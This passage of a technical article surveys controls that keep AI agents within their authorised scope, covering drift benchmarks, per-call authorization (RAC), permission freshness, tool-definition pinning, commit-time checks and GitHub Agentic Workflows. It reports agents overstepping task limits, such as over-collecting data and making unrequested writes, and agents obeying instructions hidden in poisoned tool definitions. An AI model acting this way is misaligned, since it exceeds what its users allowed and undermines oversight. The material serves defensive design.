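| Ministral-3-14B | 82.5% | 23.6% | 62.7% |
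| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 62.7% | 16.8% | 53.3% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 26.9% | 2.9% | 25.1% |

The models that completed the most tasks also drifted the most. Llama-4-Maverick rarely drifted, but it completed very few tasks. Ministral-3-14B, a fairly small model, had the best record of completing tasks within the limits. For 86% of the tasks analysed, at least one run among eight models completed the task within the limits, so most tasks did not require drift. When one of the three models with the highest drift rates drifted on a task at least once, it did so in more than four out of five attempts.

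For a read-only agent, the kind of violation matters more than the total number. Collecting too much data was the most common violation for almost every model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did this in 45% of its runs and broke each of the other three limits in 13% to 15%. Looking through a sales history or a manager's mailbox changes nothing, so a read-only check would allow these calls both at save time and at execution time. Preventing them requires an account with access to less data or a shorter list of tools.

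These percentages don't show how often agents drift in ordinary use. Cao and colleagues describe the benchmark as a stress test, and they kept a task only if the agent took a shortcut in at least two of eight trial runs. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which has the highest rate in the table, was one of the two models used for the trial runs, so its rate may be somewhat inflated. A person audited 20 of the tasks and found that the route within the limits was feasible in 70% of them, so drift may have been unavoidable in the rest. The percentages may also miss some violations, because the prepared lists include only those that someone anticipated.

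Extra planning software didn't solve the problem, because it reduced drift mostly by making the agent get less done. With a framework that makes a plan and then carries it out, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B drifted in 8% of runs instead of 61%. But among the runs that stayed within the limits, the share that completed the task fell from 94% to 23%.

Clearly stating an agent's limits in its instructions may help more. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* summarises a separate study of about 7,500 runs, which measured how often coding agents took harmless but unrequested actions. Claude Code took such actions in none of the runs when the prompt stated what it had permission to do, and in 17.1% when the researchers removed that statement.

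### Checking each call against the task

A program needs a record of the task's limits to stop drift. *Runtime Authorization Consistency Checking for MCP-based Agentic Workflows* (Zhang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents such a program, called RAC. The paper defines drift more broadly than Cao and colleagues do, because it includes agents that an attacker has misled. In its example, Alice asks an assistant to find free slots in her calendar. The assistant also has access to her email and internal messages. It reads the calendar, searches her email for background, concludes that two meetings clash and sends a message to reschedule one. Her account permits all of this, but she asked only for free slots.

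RAC runs in the program that dispatches the agent's calls. Each session starts with a grant, a structured statement of who is asking, which actions and data the task covers, and for what purpose. Alice's grant covers reading her calendar to find free slots, and rules out contacting other people. RAC then handles each call as follows:

1. It describes the call from the dispatcher's own records and ignores the model's explanation of why the call is necessary.
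2. It finds the earlier accepted call whose output this one uses, and looks up the authority that remained after that call.
3. It allows the call only if the action, data, purpose and conditions all fall within that authority.
4. If it allows the call, it works out the authority for the next step. If it refuses, it records nothing that a later call could rely on.

Authority can shrink along the way but never grow. For the data an agent may use, the rule is:

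R′ = R ∩ C

R is the set of data available before the call, C is the set that the tool's settings allow for later steps, and R′ is what remains. If R contains only Alice's calendar, no sequence of accepted calls can add her email, so RAC blocks the search before the question of messaging her colleagues arises.

The researchers compared RAC with simpler checks on 1,248 constructed sequences of calls, 1,008 of which a correct check should block.

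| Check | Sequences it failed to block, of 1,008 |
|---|---|
| No check | 1,008 |
| The initial grant only, at the start | 841 |
| A fixed list of allowed tools | 789 |
| Data in the grant or in earlier accepted calls | 624 |
| The list of tools and the data check together | 509 |
| RAC | 0 |

The check at the start, which most resembles a save-time check, missed 83% of the violations. A fixed list of tools did only slightly better, because many violations involved using a permitted tool for the wrong purpose or on the wrong data. RAC scored perfectly, but the researchers derived the correct answers from the same rules that RAC implements, so its score shows that the program follows its specification.

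A harder test used 300 plans from a language model that was given no information about RAC. Zhang and colleagues counted only decisions whose right answer followed from plain facts about the call. RAC blocked 207 of the 223 forbidden calls it reached (92.8%), while the best simpler check blocked 163 of 237 (68.8%). Neither refused a permitted call in this group. Most of the forbidden calls RAC missed used earlier notes whose origin wasn't fully recorded in the replayed plans. In a small trial with a real file server, RAC stopped nine of 29 calls and prevented all five unwanted file changes that occurred without it. In 99% of cases, the check took less than 0.4 milliseconds.

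Somebody has to write the grant, and RAC can't check whether it is right. A broad grant lets the agent drift further from its task. Writing grants is a heavy burden when a general assistant gets a new request every few minutes. The morning report has the same task every day, so its author could write one grant that covers only searching and reading yesterday's tickets. The grant would then be another stored item that someone could edit or restore from a backup, and RAC would enforce whatever version it found.

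The prototype also blocks any call that draws on the results of two earlier calls, because it can't yet combine their authority. The support-desk agent could still write its report, since it delivers the text without a tool call. If the company gave the agent a tool for filing the report, RAC would block the filing, because the text draws on dozens of tickets that the agent read in separate calls.

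## Checking again at execution time

A program that checks each tool call is only as reliable as the record it reads. Suppose the host copies the support-desk agent's configuration at 06:00 and compares every later call with that copy. Even if it makes dozens of checks before the run ends, each one uses the settings as they were at 06:00.

### What to reread, and from where

A read-only rule depends on four facts that can change during a run. The current value of each fact is stored somewhere, and there is usually a convenient copy closer to the agent.

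| Fact | Where the current value is | A copy that may be out of date |
|---|---|---|
| The read-only flag | The agent's live record in the platform's database | The settings the host loaded at the start of the run |
| The policy | The administrator's policy store | The rules that a host or gateway keeps in memory |
| The tool list and its labels | The provider's tool server, or the company's own list of classified tools | The list the host fetched at the start of the session |
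| The credential's permissions | The ticket system's account records | The permissions written into a token when the ticket system issued it |

The host can easily reread the read-only flag and the policy if both are in the company's own systems. It also needs a rule for edits made during a run. A cautious rule lets an edit remove permissions from a run in progress but not add any. If someone turns the flag on during a run, writes stop at once, but if someone turns it off, the agent stays read-only until its next run.

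Hosts rarely refresh the tool list. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) tested eleven agent frameworks and one model interface without a framework, and found that all twelve request the list at most once per session. At 06:19 the support-desk agent would therefore still be using the descriptions and labels from 06:00.

The ticket system checks an account's permissions whenever a call arrives, so the host doesn't need to look them up, and usually can't. However, if a token carries its own permissions, a service may accept it until it expires without checking the account. An administrator who withdraws write access at 06:05 should therefore find out whether tokens issued at 06:00 still allow writes.

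### The "new enemy" problem

*Zanzibar* (Pang, Caceres and colleagues, 2019) describes the system that stores permissions for Google services such as Drive, Calendar and YouTube. The system held more than two trillion records and copied them to over 30 locations, so that a server could check permissions against a nearby copy. That copy can lag behind the latest change by several seconds.

Checking access against an outdated list can cause what Pang and colleagues call the "new enemy" problem. Suppose Alice removes Bob from the list of people who can see a document, then asks Charlie to add new text to the document. Bob should not see that text, but he can if a server checks his access against a copy of the list made before his removal. The copy was correct when the server made it, but it was out of date by the time Charlie added the text.

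The same mistake could happen at the support desk with a write. The administrator makes the workspace read-only at 06:05 and tells the staff that they can now edit tickets without interference. At 06:08 a colleague rewrites ticket 4112. At 06:10 the agent overwrites her text, because its host is still using the policy it loaded at 06:00.

Zanzibar avoids the problem by recording how fresh a permission check has to be:

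1. When a user is about to save a change, the application asks Zanzibar whether the user may make it. Zanzibar answers this kind of request from the latest permissions.
2. If the answer is yes, Zanzibar returns a token that encodes the time of the check. The application stores the token with the new content.
3. When somebody later opens the content, the application sends the token back, and Zanzibar uses permissions at least as recent as the token.

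Let R be the time of Bob's removal, C the time in the token for Charlie's change, and K the time of the permissions used to check Bob. Alice removed Bob before Charlie saved, so R < C. Zanzibar guarantees that K ≥ C. Therefore K > R, so the check takes Bob's removal into account.

Zanzibar mostly checks access to older content, for which a slightly old copy of the permissions is good enough. Only about one check in a hundred carries a token less than ten seconds old, and those checks often need a slower request to another region. A company could divide its agents' calls in a similar way, checking reads against a recent copy of the policy and every write against the current one. An application using Zanzibar may still check a change separately from saving it, which leaves a gap between the two steps.

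A host can cache the results of permission checks and still enforce the current rules if it records what each result was based on. Zanzibar keys each cached result by the timestamp of the permissions used to compute it, so a server can't reuse the result for a different time. An agent's host could key its results by the version numbers of the policy and the configuration, and fetch the current numbers before each use. The host would still have to contact the source, but it could avoid evaluating the rules again. A cache with only a time limit is weaker. If a host loads a policy at 06:04 that allows writes and keeps it for five minutes, the agent can write until 06:09, even if the policy changes to read-only before then.

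### Four moments to check

Suppose the company again lets ticket agents write, and the support-desk agent also closes solved tickets. Its run lasts from 06:00 to 06:20, and it closes one ticket 30 seconds into every minute. At 06:05 the administrator makes the workspace read-only. The table compares four moments at which a program could check the current policy, and shows how long the agent could keep writing in each case. The delays used are illustrative. A call takes two seconds to get from the host's check to the database, and the ticket system takes 20 milliseconds to get from its own check to the write.

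| Moment of the check | Writes that still get through after 06:05 | Remaining exposure |
|---|---|---|
| At the start of the run | All of them, until the run ends | 15 minutes, in which the agent closes 15 tickets |
| Before each call | A call that the host checked just before 06:05 | 2 seconds |
| Just before the write | A write that the ticket system checked just before 06:05 | 20 milliseconds |
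| Inside the write | None, if the policy and the tickets are in the same database | None |

Checking at the start of a run adds little overhead, since the host reads the policy only once. It also fixes most of the problem with relying on the last save, which left five whole runs with write access in the earlier example. It suits a run of a minute or two, but if an agent works through a queue all night, an administrator would have to stop the run by hand for a new policy to take effect.

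A check before each call normally happens seconds before the call runs, but the gap grows if the call has to wait. If a person takes ten minutes to approve a call that closes a ticket, the check is ten minutes old when the ticket closes. The host should therefore check again after the person replies.

Some agents write a short program that makes many calls, and a single check may then cover all of them. *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (Shlomov, Shoham and colleagues, 2026) describes one such agent, IBM's CUGA. After the model writes its code, CUGA's policy layer scans the code for sensitive tools and pauses for a person's confirmation before running it. To stop such a program halfway through a loop that closes forty tickets, a host would need another check inside the loop.

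To check just before the write, the tool server or the ticket system has to reread the policy after the request arrives. The time between this check and the write is short, but a busy database can lengthen it, and on a system with many agents, the policy will eventually change during that time for some calls.

The ticket system closes the gap between the check and the write by reading the policy and changing the ticket in one transaction, a group of database operations that take effect together or not at all. It locks the policy so that no one else can change it until the transaction finishes. If the administrator's change comes first, the write fails; otherwise, the write happens while the policy still allows it.

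A company can add the first two checks to its own host whichever ticket system it uses. The other two need whoever runs the ticket system or its tool server to cooperate. Many web services accept a conditional request, which makes a change only if the record is still at a stated version. This protects a colleague's edit to ticket 4112, but it doesn't check the policy or anyone's approval.

### Pinning the tool definition

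Checking the policy on every call doesn't reveal whether a tool has changed since it was approved. Pinning partly solves this. When the company approves a tool, the host calculates a hash of its definition, a short string that changes if any character of the definition changes. When a later run fetches the definition, the host calculates the hash again and refuses the tool if the two hashes differ.

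| Change after approval | Does pinning catch it? |
|---|---|
| The provider rewrites a tool's description or its list of inputs | Yes |
| The provider changes `readOnlyHint` from false to true | Only if the fingerprint covers the labels |
| The provider adds `merge_tickets` | Yes, if the host refuses every tool that has no stored fingerprint |
| `read_ticket` starts clearing the unread mark, with the same definition | No |
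| The service account gains write permission | No |
| The administrator makes the workspace read-only | No |

Pinning doesn't detect the change to `read_ticket` because the fingerprint covers the provider's text about the tool, not its code. When a tool runs on the company's own machine, the host can also fingerprint the code, much as OpenClaw now compares an approved script with a snapshot. The host can't do this for a ticket system that another company runs.

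Shaikh and Montaruli recommend pinning as a defence against tool poisoning, in which a provider hides instructions to the model in a tool's definition or results. They ran 45 such scenarios with 18 models, and the agent followed the hidden instructions in 22.9% of 9,215 scored runs. Rates ranged from 0.4% to 49.7% across models. No framework in the study compared a tool's description with an earlier version. None deliberately inspected descriptions either, although one incidentally blocked some attacks because it rejects duplicate tool names.

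Their recommendations, written for a workshop in November 2026, cover three groups. The Model Context Protocol should let clients store a tool's fingerprint when they first register the tool and raise an alert if the fingerprint changes. Frameworks should scan descriptions for suspicious text and ask a person to approve any new or changed description. Companies that deploy agents should accept only servers they have listed, preferably with signed tool definitions, and should treat the choice of model as a security decision.

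Shaikh and Montaruli tested the scanning but not the pinning. Their scanner rejected 20 of the 45 scenarios and flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions, often because one tool's description mentioned another tool by name. The scanner's errors matter for pinning because a definition that was deceptive when the company approved it will still match its fingerprint every morning. A person should therefore read the definition before the host stores its fingerprint.

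The maintainers of MCP's software kit rejected a report from the two researchers about definitions that change after approval. They replied that protection comes from the host's review of tool calls, not from a notification that an attacker controls. That is a fair objection to relying on the provider's change notices, but a fingerprint that the host calculates itself doesn't depend on those notices.

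Pinning also produces false alarms, because even a harmless correction to a description changes the fingerprint. An unattended run then produces no report. If the agent's account is read-only, the host could reasonably raise an alert and continue, but if the account can write, the host should refuse the tool until someone has looked at the change.

### One complete approval at the moment of the write

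An agent that may make some writes needs more than a current policy. Under the commit-time authorisation that *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* proposes, the receiving service applies a write only if at least one complete justification for that exact write is valid at that moment. A justification has up to five parts:

| Part | What it means for closing ticket 4112 |
|---|---|
| A live grant | The manager's approval for this action still stands |
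| Current premises | The ticket is still at the version she approved |
| Completed dependencies | Any step that had to come first, such as a refund, has finished |
| An exact match | The request names the same ticket, operation and content as the approval |
| A permitted path | Nobody has cancelled or replaced the run that is sending the request |

Every policy must require the grant and the exact match. Other requirements depend on the kind of write, and different systems often supply the facts needed to check them. An approval service may hold the manager's decision, the ticket system records the version, and the host tracks whether the run is still active. The agent can pass along a reference to a justification, but it can't supply these facts.

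All the parts must come from the same justification. Suppose a manager gives approval 3 for closing the ticket at version 7. The customer then replies, which creates version 8. A second manager gives approval 4 for version 8 and then withdraws it, but nobody withdraws approval 3.

| | Approval 3 | Approval 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Does it still stand? | Yes | No |
| Does it cover version 8, the current one? | No | Yes |

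A program might test separately whether some approval still stands and whether some approval covers the current version. Approval 3 satisfies one test and approval 4 satisfies the other, so the program closes the ticket, although no approval that still stands covers version 8. Santos-Grueiro calls this evidence pooling. The faulty test and the correct one differ only in where they place "there is a justification J":

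Faulty: (there is a J whose grant is live) and (there is a J whose premises are current)

Correct: there is a J whose grant is live and whose premises are current

To enforce the correct version, each system labels its statement with its justification's identifier, and the service rejects any set of statements with different identifiers. The rule can also allow a legitimate write. If approval 4 were still valid, the ticket would close under it despite the outdated approval 3. Pooling has appeared only in test cases that Santos-Grueiro built, and none of the 17 security advisories he reviewed describes it, so it is better treated as a design flaw to prevent than as a known source of incidents.

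The morning report needs very little of this checking. There is no live grant for any write, so the ticket system can refuse every write without examining versions or dependencies.

### What the final check stopped

Santos-Grueiro built CommitGate, a program that selects a complete justification and passes the request to the receiving service, which checks again as part of the write. He compared it with three alternatives on three small systems: a web page with accounts, a ticket service, and a service to which agents publish their work. Each defence faced four authorised and four unauthorised writes on each system, or 12 of each in total. All four defences allowed every authorised write. The table shows how many unauthorised writes each one allowed.

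| Unauthorised case | No check | Recheck of the resource before the write | Atomic final check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fact changed before the check | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| A fact changed between the check and the write | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Someone forged a statement | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| A required part was missing | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Total | 12 of 12 | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

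"Atomic" means that the check and the write happen in one indivisible step. The recheck failed partly because of timing and partly because it covered only the resource, such as the ticket and its version, rather than the whole justification. The last column describes two equally safe defences, the service's own atomic check alone and CommitGate followed by that check. The safety therefore came from the atomic check, which a company could build without CommitGate. CommitGate added clearer refusals, since it could name a missing part.

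These cases are constructed, and their correct answers follow from the same rules that the final check applies, so nine out of 12 is not an estimate of how often a recheck fails in practice.

A second experiment tested the timing of a check separately from the facts it covers. Approvals and tickets were in different services, and five models each prepared the same write repeatedly, 300 times in all. Checking only the ticket's version let through every write whose approval had been withdrawn. A program that reread both services just before the write stopped writes whose approval had already been withdrawn, but it let through every one whose approval was withdrawn between the rereading and the write.

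The final check also worked with an unmodified agent framework. In the earlier test, LangChain had carried out all 28 writes whose approval had lapsed while they were waiting. In matching runs with one check added before the tool and another in the ticket service, it carried out none. In a larger set of runs, the agents attempted 131 writes. The checks allowed all 62 that had a current approval for the exact action and refused the other 69.

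### Separate owners and single-use reservations

The ticket system can't lock a record in someone else's database. If approvals are in a separate service, the manager may withdraw one in the instant after the ticket system reads it. Santos-Grueiro's answer is a reservation, a short-lived permit that works in three steps:

1. The approval service checks the justification. If it is valid, the service issues a reservation that names the exact write, the ticket's version, an expiry time and a random number that it never uses again.
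2. The host sends the reservation to the ticket system with the write.
3. In a single transaction, the ticket system checks the reservation, records its number as used and changes the ticket. If anyone presents the same reservation again, the ticket system refuses it.

A withdrawn approval still works for a short period, because withdrawing it doesn't cancel a reservation already issued. If a reservation lasts for a time τ and each service's clock is within ε of the true time, the ticket system can accept the reservation for at most τ + 2ε after its issue. With a one-second reservation issued just before 06:05, the support-desk agent could still close one ticket about a second after the administrator's change. To eliminate this period, the two services would need a way to cancel reservations or to commit their changes together.

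Reservations that expire sooner reduce the exposure but make more legitimate writes fail. In one test, sixteen workers shared a single client program, which typically took 342 milliseconds to use a reservation after receiving it. Almost no writes completed when reservations lasted 100 milliseconds. When each worker had its own program, the delay fell to about 21 milliseconds, and over 95% of writes to different records completed with 100-millisecond reservations. Nearly all of them completed with 300-millisecond reservations.

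When sixteen workers tried to change the same record at once, one attempt in sixteen (6.25%) succeeded. The successful write moved the record to a new version, and the other fifteen workers held reservations for the old one, so their writes were refused. With four workers, one attempt in four succeeded. Longer reservations made no difference. The refusals are correct, since nobody had approved those changes for the new version, but each refused agent has to read the record again and get a new approval. A company with many agents working on the same few tickets would do better to assign each ticket to one agent at a time.

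### What the proofs assume

Santos-Grueiro also proved properties of a mathematical model of the design and verified the proofs with Lean, a program that checks each logical step. The main result is that every write recorded by the receiving service had a complete, valid justification at the moment it took effect. This holds under several assumptions:

- The policy lists every fact that matters. If it leaves one out, a forbidden write can pass even an atomic check.
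- Every protected write goes through the checking service. A shell command that reaches the database by another route is outside the proof.
- The check and the write are one indivisible step.
- The systems that supply the facts are honest, and each identifier belongs to one justification. If a system reuses an identifier, the two approvals for ticket 4112 could pass as one.
- For reservations, the clocks agree within a known limit.

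Lean also checked 20 counterexamples, which show the limits of particular checks and assumptions. The proofs don't show that the actual software matches the model, and they don't cover crash recovery.

The model also keeps the policy fixed while agents run, but an administrator may need to make a workspace read-only at 06:05, while agents are running. A company can handle this by treating the switch to read-only as a change in a fact that the policy checks. The fixed rule would be that a write needs a current permission from the workspace, and the administrator would withdraw that permission. If she rewrote the rule instead, the proof wouldn't cover the change.

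### Delay, outages and half-finished runs

Checking every write should add little delay to an agent's run. In Santos-Grueiro's tests, the whole path from checking the justification through the reservation to the finished write typically took 47 to 57 milliseconds. CommitGate added less than a millisecond compared with a simpler program that applied the same rules, and most of the remaining time was spent issuing the reservation and writing to the database. Running the approval and ticket services on separate machines added about three milliseconds. At 57 milliseconds each, the 15 writes that the support-desk agent attempts after 06:05 would take less than a second in a twenty-minute run. Checking hundreds of reads one after another could cause a more significant delay, but a recent copy of the policy is usually enough for those checks. Zanzibar answered more than 95% of its checks within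 10 milliseconds.

An outage is a more serious problem. If the policy service is down and the system fails closed, every agent that needs a check stops working. Pang and colleagues made high availability a goal because a Google service has to deny its users access when it gets no answer from Zanzibar. They report availability above 99.999% over three years, with less than two minutes of worldwide downtime in each quarter, which few companies could match for an internal policy service.

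Zanzibar's servers can also keep answering when they can't reach the store that holds their configuration, by using a version they already have. That is a sensible compromise for a service that a billion people depend on, but for a read-only rule it would allow writes under an old policy. A company can instead have the host refuse writes when it can't reach the policy service, but let the agent keep using the reading tools the company has examined, so the manager still gets the morning report. An agent that closes tickets can list the ones it meant to close and request a new check for each when the service returns. If the policy is in the same database as the tickets, the problem hardly arises, since a database failure stops all writes anyway. Santos-Grueiro did not test how his design behaves when an approval service fails.

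The remaining objection is that a refusal can stop a run partway. An agent may email a customer that her ticket is closed and then be refused when it tries to close it. The customer is left with a false message, which may be worse than allowing one late change. This can't happen with an agent that was never supposed to write, because its first write is refused and nothing is left half done. For other agents, the developer can put related steps into one transaction, or have the agent close the ticket before sending the email, so that any refusal comes before the customer is told.

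Agents can often find an acceptable way to continue after a refusal. In Santos-Grueiro's coding tasks, the owner silently withdrew permission to publish to the live system, but the instructions also named a separately approved test system. After a refusal, GPT, Fable and Sonnet published to the test system in 11 of 12 runs and stopped in the other. When the approval wasn't checked, the same models published to the live system in all 12. Results varied more between models on 42 service tasks with a legitimate way forward, such as getting approval for the ticket's new version. GPT found it in 30 tasks, Sonnet in 16 and Qwen in 9.

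Some halts are unnecessary, because a harmless edit also changes a ticket's version number. In the LangChain runs, such edits caused three or four refusals for each model. Tying an approval only to the facts it depends on avoids most of them. Santos-Grueiro tested nine writes alongside harmless changes, and all nine went through when each approval was tied to its own action and the facts behind it. The final check refused all nine when approvals were tied instead to a counter that rose with any change in the service.

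## Designs that check at both points

A company can check the support-desk agent at save time, so that the author can fix a violation, and again at execution time, to catch later changes. The two checks share most of their code, so building both takes little more work than building one.

### A minimal design

In the pseudocode below, both checks call `permitted_tools` to work out which tools an agent may use. `labels` is the company's own list of which tools read and which write.

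```
permitted_tools(agent, policy, labels):
    if agent.read_only or policy.read_only:
        return the tools in agent.tools that labels marks "reads"
    return agent.tools

save(user, old, new):
    policy, labels = current values
    if old.read_only and not new.read_only and user is not an administrator:
        reject: "Only an administrator can turn off read-only"
    forbidden = new.tools minus permitted_tools(new, policy, labels)
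    if forbidden is not empty:
        reject: name each forbidden tool and the rule it breaks
    store new

call(agent_id, tool, arguments):
    agent, policy, labels = current values; refuse if any is missing
    if tool is not in permitted_tools(agent, policy, labels):
        refuse, and record the reason
    send the call with the agent's credential   (read-only for a read-only agent)
```

When the author saves the morning report with the read-only flag on, the function returns `search_tickets` and `read_ticket`. The agent's list also contains `update_ticket`, so the editor rejects the save and names that tool. In the earlier example, where the company at first let ticket agents write, five runs kept their write access after Wednesday's policy change. With this design, the first attempt to update a ticket on Thursday fails, because `call` reads the policy again.

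The function returns only tools labeled "reads", so a new tool such as `merge_tickets` stays blocked until somebody classifies it. Because the function doesn't check arguments, a tool like `execute_sql`, which can read on one call and write on the next, needs either the label "writes" or a separate version that connects through a database account without write permission. A fuller design would also keep a run read-only until it ends, even if an administrator turned the flag off partway through.

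A shared function keeps the save-time and execution-time checks from disagreeing about the rule, though each check still supplies its own facts. Two separately written rules would soon disagree. For example, if the editor treated unlabelled tools as read-only and the host treated them as able to write, an author could save an agent with the unlabelled tool `merge_tickets`, but the agent would fail every morning. GitLab's server had a related fault when it looked up the rules for web sessions during sessions on a user's own machine.

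The read-only credential protects against mistakes in the function and its inputs. If the company mislabels `update_ticket` as a reader, both checks let it through, but the ticket system still blocks the update because the account can't write. This protection works only if somebody has assigned the right account. When an administrator makes a whole workspace read-only, agents that used to write still have accounts with write permission, and only the check in `call` stops them from writing until she changes those accounts too.

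### Refusing the run or removing the tool

At save time, the platform should reject the configuration and give the reason, since the author is there to fix it. If it silently removed `update_ticket`, the author might still believe the agent could close tickets.

If a new policy forbids `update_ticket` by the 06:00 run, the right response depends on the agent's job. The morning report needs only searching and reading, so the host can drop the tool, tell the model that it is unavailable and continue the run. But an agent that closes solved tickets and emails the customers might announce closures that never happened, so the host should refuse that run before its first call.

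A list of tool names doesn't show which kind of agent the host is dealing with, so the author can mark each tool as required or optional when saving the agent. If the policy excludes a required tool, the host refuses the run. If it excludes an optional tool, the host removes that tool and continues the run. An unmarked tool should count as required, because a missing report is easier to correct than a false email. The host should notify the agent's owner whether it refuses the run or removes a tool, since the owner might otherwise see only a successful run in the history.

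If the policy changes during a run, the tool's description is already in the model's context, and the model may have started work that depends on the tool. The host can then only refuse the call, which sometimes leaves that work half-finished.

### Configurations older than the rule

A company that introduces a read-only rule may already have hundreds of agents. If the company exempts them, each agent keeps its write access until someone edits that agent. If the company enforces the rule on them without warning, their owners find out when reports go missing.

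The company can avoid most of this by running `permitted_tools` over every stored configuration while the new policy is still a draft. This produces a list of the agents that would lose tools, with their owners, and takes almost no work because the function already exists. The company can then write to the owners with a date when the execution-time check will start applying the rule to every agent, whether or not its configuration has been edited. If agents are already overwriting tickets, the rule has to apply immediately, but the company can still use the list to see whose work will stop.

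Old records may lack the read-only flag. The company should fill in the missing values before the date and treat any still missing as "on".

Some agents will need longer. An exception for them belongs in the policy, where the execution-time check reads it, and it should have an end date. *Frontmatter*, the settings guide for GitHub's agent system, describes such exceptions for the system's threat-detection rules. Each exception must include a reason and may include an expiry date, after which the rule applies again.

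### Who may turn the flag off

Anyone who can edit an agent can safely be allowed to turn on its read-only flag. Turning it off should require an administrator, because the company can lose its tickets if someone does so by mistake. The check in `save` therefore compares the flag's old and new values. Import scripts and restored backups should also go through `save`, so that an older copy can't overwrite a newer setting unnoticed.

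An author who can't turn the flag off could still create a new agent with the same tools and leave the flag off. The flag protects against careless edits, but it doesn't stop authors who are allowed to create agents that write. To stop them, the company needs a read-only policy for the whole workspace or a limit on the accounts each author may choose.

An agent must not be able to edit its own configuration, because `call` trusts the stored record. If the agent turned off its read-only flag there, the next execution-time check would let it write. A read-only rule already forbids such an edit, since the change outlives the run, but the agent might still reach the record through a shell, a mislabelled tool or another agent. The platform should refuse every change to configurations, policies and labels that comes from an agent's account, whichever tools the agent has. An agent can still suggest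 a change for a person to review and save.

### Everything the controls allow

A company needs a way to say whether such a design is correct. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, state a condition that fits: everything the implementation allows must also be allowed by the approved policy. In symbols, slightly adapted:

α(E(M(P))) ⊆ A(P)

P is the approved policy, and M(P) is the set of credentials and rules a company uses to implement it. E(M(P)) contains every effect those controls would let through. The function α translates these effects into the policy's own terms, and A(P) is the set of effects the policy allows.

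For the support desk, P is the rule that the agent must not change any ticket. Suppose the company has removed `update_ticket` from the list but left the agent with a shell and an account that can write. E(M(P)) then includes a web request from the shell that sets the status of ticket 4112 to "closed". α translates this request into a ticket change, which A(P) doesn't contain. The implementation breaks the condition even if the agent has never closed a ticket, because the condition covers everything the controls would permit.

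The condition runs in one direction only. Controls that also block `search_tickets` satisfy it, though the manager gets no report.

Zhou and Zhang illustrate the failure with email. A user permits an agent to send one summary to Alice, and the system records this correctly. It then issues a credential with a general permission to send mail. The mail service finds the credential valid and would deliver the summary even if the agent addressed it to Bob. Each component applied its own rule correctly, but the restriction was lost when the system turned the policy into a credential. A read-only flag can be lost in the same way if the platform requests a token for "tickets" without specifying read access.

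A program can verify the condition if three demanding assumptions hold. First, the policy and tool descriptions must be simple enough for a program to decide every case. The pseudocode easily meets this requirement because it compares short lists. Second, the translation α must include every effect a call could have, so a single wrong label violates this assumption. Third, no route may bypass the controls, as an open shell would.

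Zhou and Zhang suggest replacing simple labels with effect contracts, which state what data a tool may access, where it may send that data and what it may change. A contract for `read_ticket` could state that the tool clears the unread mark, and the company's policy could then permit that one change. The check misses any effect the contract leaves out, and it blocks useful work when the contract lists an effect the tool never has. Someone also has to update the contract whenever the provider changes the tool.

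### GitHub Agentic Workflows

GitHub Agentic Workflows runs agents on GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for automated jobs. An author writes one text file with two parts. The settings at the top, known as the frontmatter, cover the schedule, permissions, tools and network access. Below them are the instructions to the model, in ordinary language. A command compiles the file into a lock file, which GitHub Actions then runs, so compilation is the main save-time step. As GitHub's *Compilation Process* explains, the compiler validates the settings, copies them into the lock file and pins outside components to exact versions. Some parts of the workflow stay open until the run:

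| Part | When GitHub settles it |
|---|---|
| Schedule, permissions, tool list and network rules | At compilation |
| Actions (reusable steps, often from other repositories) | At compilation, usually as one exact version of the code |
| Plugins for the agent program | At compilation, which fails if the compiler can't find an exact version |
| Skills (packages of instructions for the model) with no version specified | At every run, from the current copy |
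| The author's instructions | At every run |

According to GitHub's *Editing Workflows*, edits to the instructions take effect on the next run without compilation, but any change to tools or permissions requires compiling again. This division is sensible for a read-only rule because a colleague can reword the morning report's instructions on GitHub's website but can't give the agent a new tool that way. Skills without a version are less well controlled, since their maintainer can change what the model reads each morning and the compiler only warns about them. For a tool server on another company's machines, compilation fixes the address and the list of allowed tools, but the provider can still change the code behind them.

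#### What the hash detects

The first line of the lock file contains a hash of the settings, as GitHub's *Workflow Structure* shows. When the workflow runs, a program recomputes the hash from the source file and compares the two. Under GitHub's draft *Frontmatter Hash Specification* (2026), the hash covers the settings, those of any imported files, and the version numbers of the compiler, the firewall and the gateway for MCP tools. The draft lists individual fields, but the current software hashes the whole text of the settings, so even editing a comment changes the hash.

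The hash normally leaves out the author's instructions. An option called `inlined-imports` includes them in the hash, according to GitHub's *Frontmatter Reference*. A company that relies on an instruction such as "do not close issues" would want that option on, although a hash cannot ensure that the model follows the instruction.

If the hashes differ, the software opens a GitHub issue to alert the maintainers, but the specification doesn't require the run to stop. The risk of continuing depends on what the author changed. If she deletes a writing tool from the source file and forgets to compile, anyone who opens the source sees a read-only agent, but the lock file still contains the tool. If she adds a writing tool and forgets to compile, the agent doesn't have it yet.

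GitHub describes the hash as a way to catch accidents and warns against treating it as a security boundary. Anyone with write access to the repository can change the settings, recompile, and submit both files together, and the hashes will match, so the specification recommends mandatory code review. The hash also causes false alarms, because upgrading the compiler makes every lock file look outdated until someone recompiles them all.

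#### The agent job and the job that writes

The stronger protection is in how GitHub divides the run. GitHub Actions assigns permissions to each job separately and doesn't change them while the job is running. By default, the job that runs the agent has read-only permissions. If the agent wants to add a comment, it writes a structured request to a file, and nothing changes in the repository yet. GitHub's *Security Architecture* describes the steps that follow:

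1. The agent's job ends, and GitHub stores the file of requests.
2. A detection job, also without write access, starts a separate agent. It uses the same AI engine as the first agent, but its instructions are to search the file for leaked secrets, malicious code and policy violations.
3. If the detection job approves, a separate job with limited write permissions cleans the text and carries out the requests. It accepts only the kinds of write that the author declared in the settings, known as safe outputs, and can limit their number.

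If the detection job fails, GitHub doesn't start the writing job. A single job couldn't give the same protection, because it would hold write permission while a model was processing untrusted text.

Suppose the support desk kept its tickets as GitHub issues. The morning report's author could declare one safe output, a new discussion post, with a maximum of one per run. If the agent asked to close forty issues, no job would carry out the request. If the author declared no safe outputs, the compiler wouldn't generate a job that can write.

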